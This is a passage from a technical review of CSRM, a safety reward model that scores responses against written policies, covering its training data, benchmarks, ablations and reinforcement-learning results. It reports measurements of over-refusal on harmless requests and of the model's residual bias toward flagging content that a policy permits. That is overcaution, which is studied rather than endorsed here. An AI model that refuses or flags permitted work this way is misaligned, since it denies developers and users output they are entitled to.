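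Their first kind of augmentation pairs each conversation with two newly written policies, one that the response violates and one that it follows. Because the conversation is the same in both examples, the model can't predict both labels without reading the policy. This produces 260,000 classification examples. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, changing what a policy permits while keeping the record of the agent's actions fixed.

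The second kind trains ranking. A language model rewrites a guideline to make it stricter or more lenient, and the two wordings form a pair for responses that violate the guideline's category. This produces 198,000 examples.

A rewrite that sounds stricter may not be stricter in practice. The team therefore keeps a pair only if a statistical test shows which wording is stricter. The test uses the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, which gives the range of true rates compatible with an observed count. If one wording leads to a harsher judgement on 35 of 40 responses, the 95% interval is 73% to 96%. This is entirely above 50%, so that wording is very probably stricter. With 7 of 8 responses, the observed rate is the same, but the evidence is not convincing because the interval runs from 47% to almost 100% and so includes 50%.

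Two of the researchers also checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, and 85% had the intended order, so some of the ranking labels are probably wrong or at least debatable.

The test shows which wording is stricter but not by how much, and Jiang and colleagues give this as the reason a margin in the ranking loss hurts performance. With a smaller Qwen3 backbone, raising the margin m from 0 to 0.5 and then 1 lowered the F1 score on CoSApien, a benchmark of written policies, from 89.0 to 84.2 and then 75.7. In the sword-fight example, a margin of 1 more than doubles the loss's gradient, from 0.14 to 0.31. It would also push scores apart when the two policies hardly differ.

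### CoSApien and DynaBench

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoSApien, a test of whether language models follow written safety policies. It has 40 prompts for each of five policies, which cover a game developer, a film producer, a public prosecutor, a language-learning service and a publisher for Arab and Islamic regions. Some prompts ask for content that the policy allows, some for content it forbids, and some for both.

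CoSApien contains no finished responses, so Jiang and colleagues generated 200 with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older model with little safety training. CSRM classified them with an F1 of 94.6, compared with 86.9 for the next best model, ShieldGemma-9B.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, which has longer policies and conversations. Its test set contains 543 dialogues, and the policies have 1 to 91 rules, with a median of 10. Many rules, such as a ban on offering discounts, concern business rather than safety.

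CSRM achieved an F1 of 75.8 on DynaBench, only 2.4 points above the 73.4 its backbone scored before any safety training. A classifier that flagged every dialogue would score 65.9, because 267 of the 543 test dialogues contain violations. Hoover and colleagues reported 73.1 for their DynaGuard-8B, but Feng and colleagues later measured 77.3 for the same model, so it is uncertain whether CSRM outperforms it.

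The result is more impressive because CSRM was not trained on DynaBench data. Hoover and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DynaBench's training set, and it scored 75.4 to 75.9, about the same as CSRM.

The testing procedure may also affect the score. Some policies were too long for CSRM's backbone, so the team used a word-matching search to select the 20 most relevant rules. The team then judged each assistant turn separately and flagged the dialogue if any turn failed. If errors were independent, a 5% false alarm rate per turn would become 19% over four turns.

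In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that DynaBench tests instruction following more than safety, because it includes rules such as "Never use emojis". This would help explain why an ordinary instruction-trained model does so well on it.

### Data and losses in the ablations

The ablations remove one or both kinds of augmentation. The first four result columns of the next table give F1 scores. Calibration error is in percentage points, as before, but uses a smoothed average. The last two columns give accuracy at ranking strict and lenient policies from augmented BeaverTails data, and at ranking *Safe RLHF* responses.

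| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien | DynaBench | Calibration error, CoSApien | Ranking policies | Ranking responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone before training | 76.2 | 91.2 | 81.4 | 73.4 | 16.9 | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| Neither augmentation | 89.8 | 93.6 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 14.1 | 58.3% | 66.1% |
| Strictness pairs only | 91.0 | 95.3 | 81.5 | 69.2 | 12.3 | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| Both augmentations | 91.1 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 75.8 | 7.6 | 78.2% | 76.3% |

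The generated policies account for nearly all the improvement on CoSApien. On DynaBench, they mostly recover performance that the rest of the training took away. Training without either augmentation lowered the backbone's score from 73.4 to 66.8, which is hardly better than the score for flagging every dialogue. Training mainly on standard lists of harms seems to have weakened the backbone's ability to follow unfamiliar rules.

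The strictness pairs greatly improved both kinds of ranking. They also raised classification F1 on three of the four tests and lowered it by only 0.9 points on the fourth, CoSApien. Adding more ranking data therefore did not noticeably interfere with classification.

Adding the generated policies may have made the model's scores worse, even though F1 on WildGuardMix stayed at 95.3. The area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the scores separate unsafe responses from safe ones across all thresholds, fell from 98.5 to 95.1 on the same dataset, below the 96.8 of the untrained backbone. This matters for a reward model because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, not just the verdicts.

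Jiang and colleagues credit the strictness pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but their figures only partly support this. On CoSApien, those pairs reduced the error by 1.8 points and the generated policies by another 4.7. On BeaverTails, the reductions were 0.7 and 3.2 points. The strictness pairs helped more only on WildGuardMix, where they reduced the error from 5.7 to 3.3 before the generated policies raised it to 4.7.

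None of these ablations separates the effect of joint training from the effect of the new data, because they all remove training examples and keep both losses. Removing the strictness pairs, for example, removes about 70% of the ranking examples. A cleaner test would compare CSRM with two specialist models, one trained on all the classification data with only the classification loss, and the other trained on all the ranking data with only the ranking loss.

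### Training policies on the reward

A policy that covers only safety gives little basis for scoring a good answer above a refusal. Jiang and colleagues tested CSRM on two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, where it had the highest F1 scores of the models they compared, 94.1 and 83.1. They replaced each response with "Sure." followed by the prompt, so the test measures false alarms on harmless requests but doesn't compare an answer with a refusal.

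The separate helpfulness model is therefore essential when training a language model. The team multiplied its score by the safety reward and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on each of the five CoSApien policies, using two algorithms. Reward distillation uses pairs of stored responses and trains the language model to match its preferences between them to the differences in their rewards. REINFORCE++ samples new responses during training, as PPO does, but without a separate network to estimate future reward.

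The table averages the results over the five policies. Before training, the language model averaged 0.67 for safety and 4.63 for helpfulness.

| Source of the safety reward | Reward distillation: safety / helpfulness / combined | REINFORCE++: safety / helpfulness / combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.70 / 4.83 / 3.31 | 0.73 / 4.44 / 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.87 / 4.12 / 3.51 | 0.90 / 3.61 / 3.28 |
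| CSRM | 0.88 / 4.30 / 3.67 | 0.81 / 4.80 / 3.87 |

CSRM had the best combined score with both algorithms. With REINFORCE++, though, the language models it produced were less safe under all five policies than those produced with the untrained Llama backbone. They scored higher overall because they were much more helpful.

How good that trade looks depends on how the combined score treats unsafe responses. Zhang and colleagues originally defined the score so that a helpful but unsafe response lowers it. The published CSRM scores are close to average safety multiplied by average helpfulness, which suggests that unsafe responses counted as zero.

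If so, the original score can be recovered from the table. With REINFORCE++, safe responses contribute 3.87 of CSRM's 4.80 points of helpfulness, and unsafe ones contribute 0.93. Subtracting the unsafe points from the safe ones gives 2.94 for CSRM, compared with 2.96 for the untrained backbone. With reward distillation, CSRM still scores slightly higher, at 3.03 to 2.90. The experiments therefore support using CSRM to train more helpful policies, but its overall advantage depends on the penalty for unsafe responses.

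### Written policies compared with heads

A written policy can include exceptions and distinctions that nobody anticipated during training. The game developer's policy in CoSApien, for instance, allows insults aimed at a nationality in a war story but forbids insults based on religion or race. CSRM can take such a rule as text, while a model with fixed heads would need new ratings and more training.

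The model still has to apply the written policy correctly. Jiang and colleagues tested this on BeaverTails responses that violate a single category. CSRM flagged 84.3% of them under a policy that banned the category, and 71.8% after they deleted the category from the policy. When they replaced the ban with explicit permission, the share fell to 13.5%. A developer therefore can't rely on deleting a rule to make the model permissive. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CSRM keeps some bias from its training towards common safety norms.

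Other models have the same weakness. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) deleted only the rules that a response had violated and counted how often the verdict changed to safe, as it should. DynaGuard-8B's verdict did so in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B without special training and 82% for the same model with explicit reasoning. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. A model with fixed heads has no list of rules in its input, so it can't make this kind of mistake.

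CSRM is also unreliable when a policy contradicts itself. It flagged about 91% of violating responses when the policy banned their category, 2% when the policy allowed it, and 27% when the policy did both. Excluding categories with very few examples, the last figure ranged from 9% for privacy to 83% for financial crime. If a long policy both forbade and allowed sharing the details requested in the email example, CSRM would probably accept the informative answer, whatever the developer intended.

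Long policies are difficult even for much stronger models. In *SafePyramid*, each policy has about 20 rules, and the model must identify exactly which ones a conversation violates. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, succeeded in 54.0% of cases with independent rules, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policies also used invented concepts. Exact matching is demanding because even a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time would find the full set in only 54% of cases if its errors were independent.

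CSRM has the easier task of giving one overall score, but that score doesn't show which rule was broken. A developer would have to run CSRM ten times, with one rule each time, to get the ten separate scores that ENCORE gives in a single pass. CSRM also has no aggregation weights for the rules, so their relative importance has to come from the wording of the policy.

All the rules share CSRM's output as well as its backbone, so training on one can affect judgements under any other. Performance on DynaBench fell by 6.6 points after training without the generated policies, which suggests that this risk is real. Adding the generated policies reversed the loss, but without specialists trained on individual rules for comparison, it is unclear whether some interference remains.
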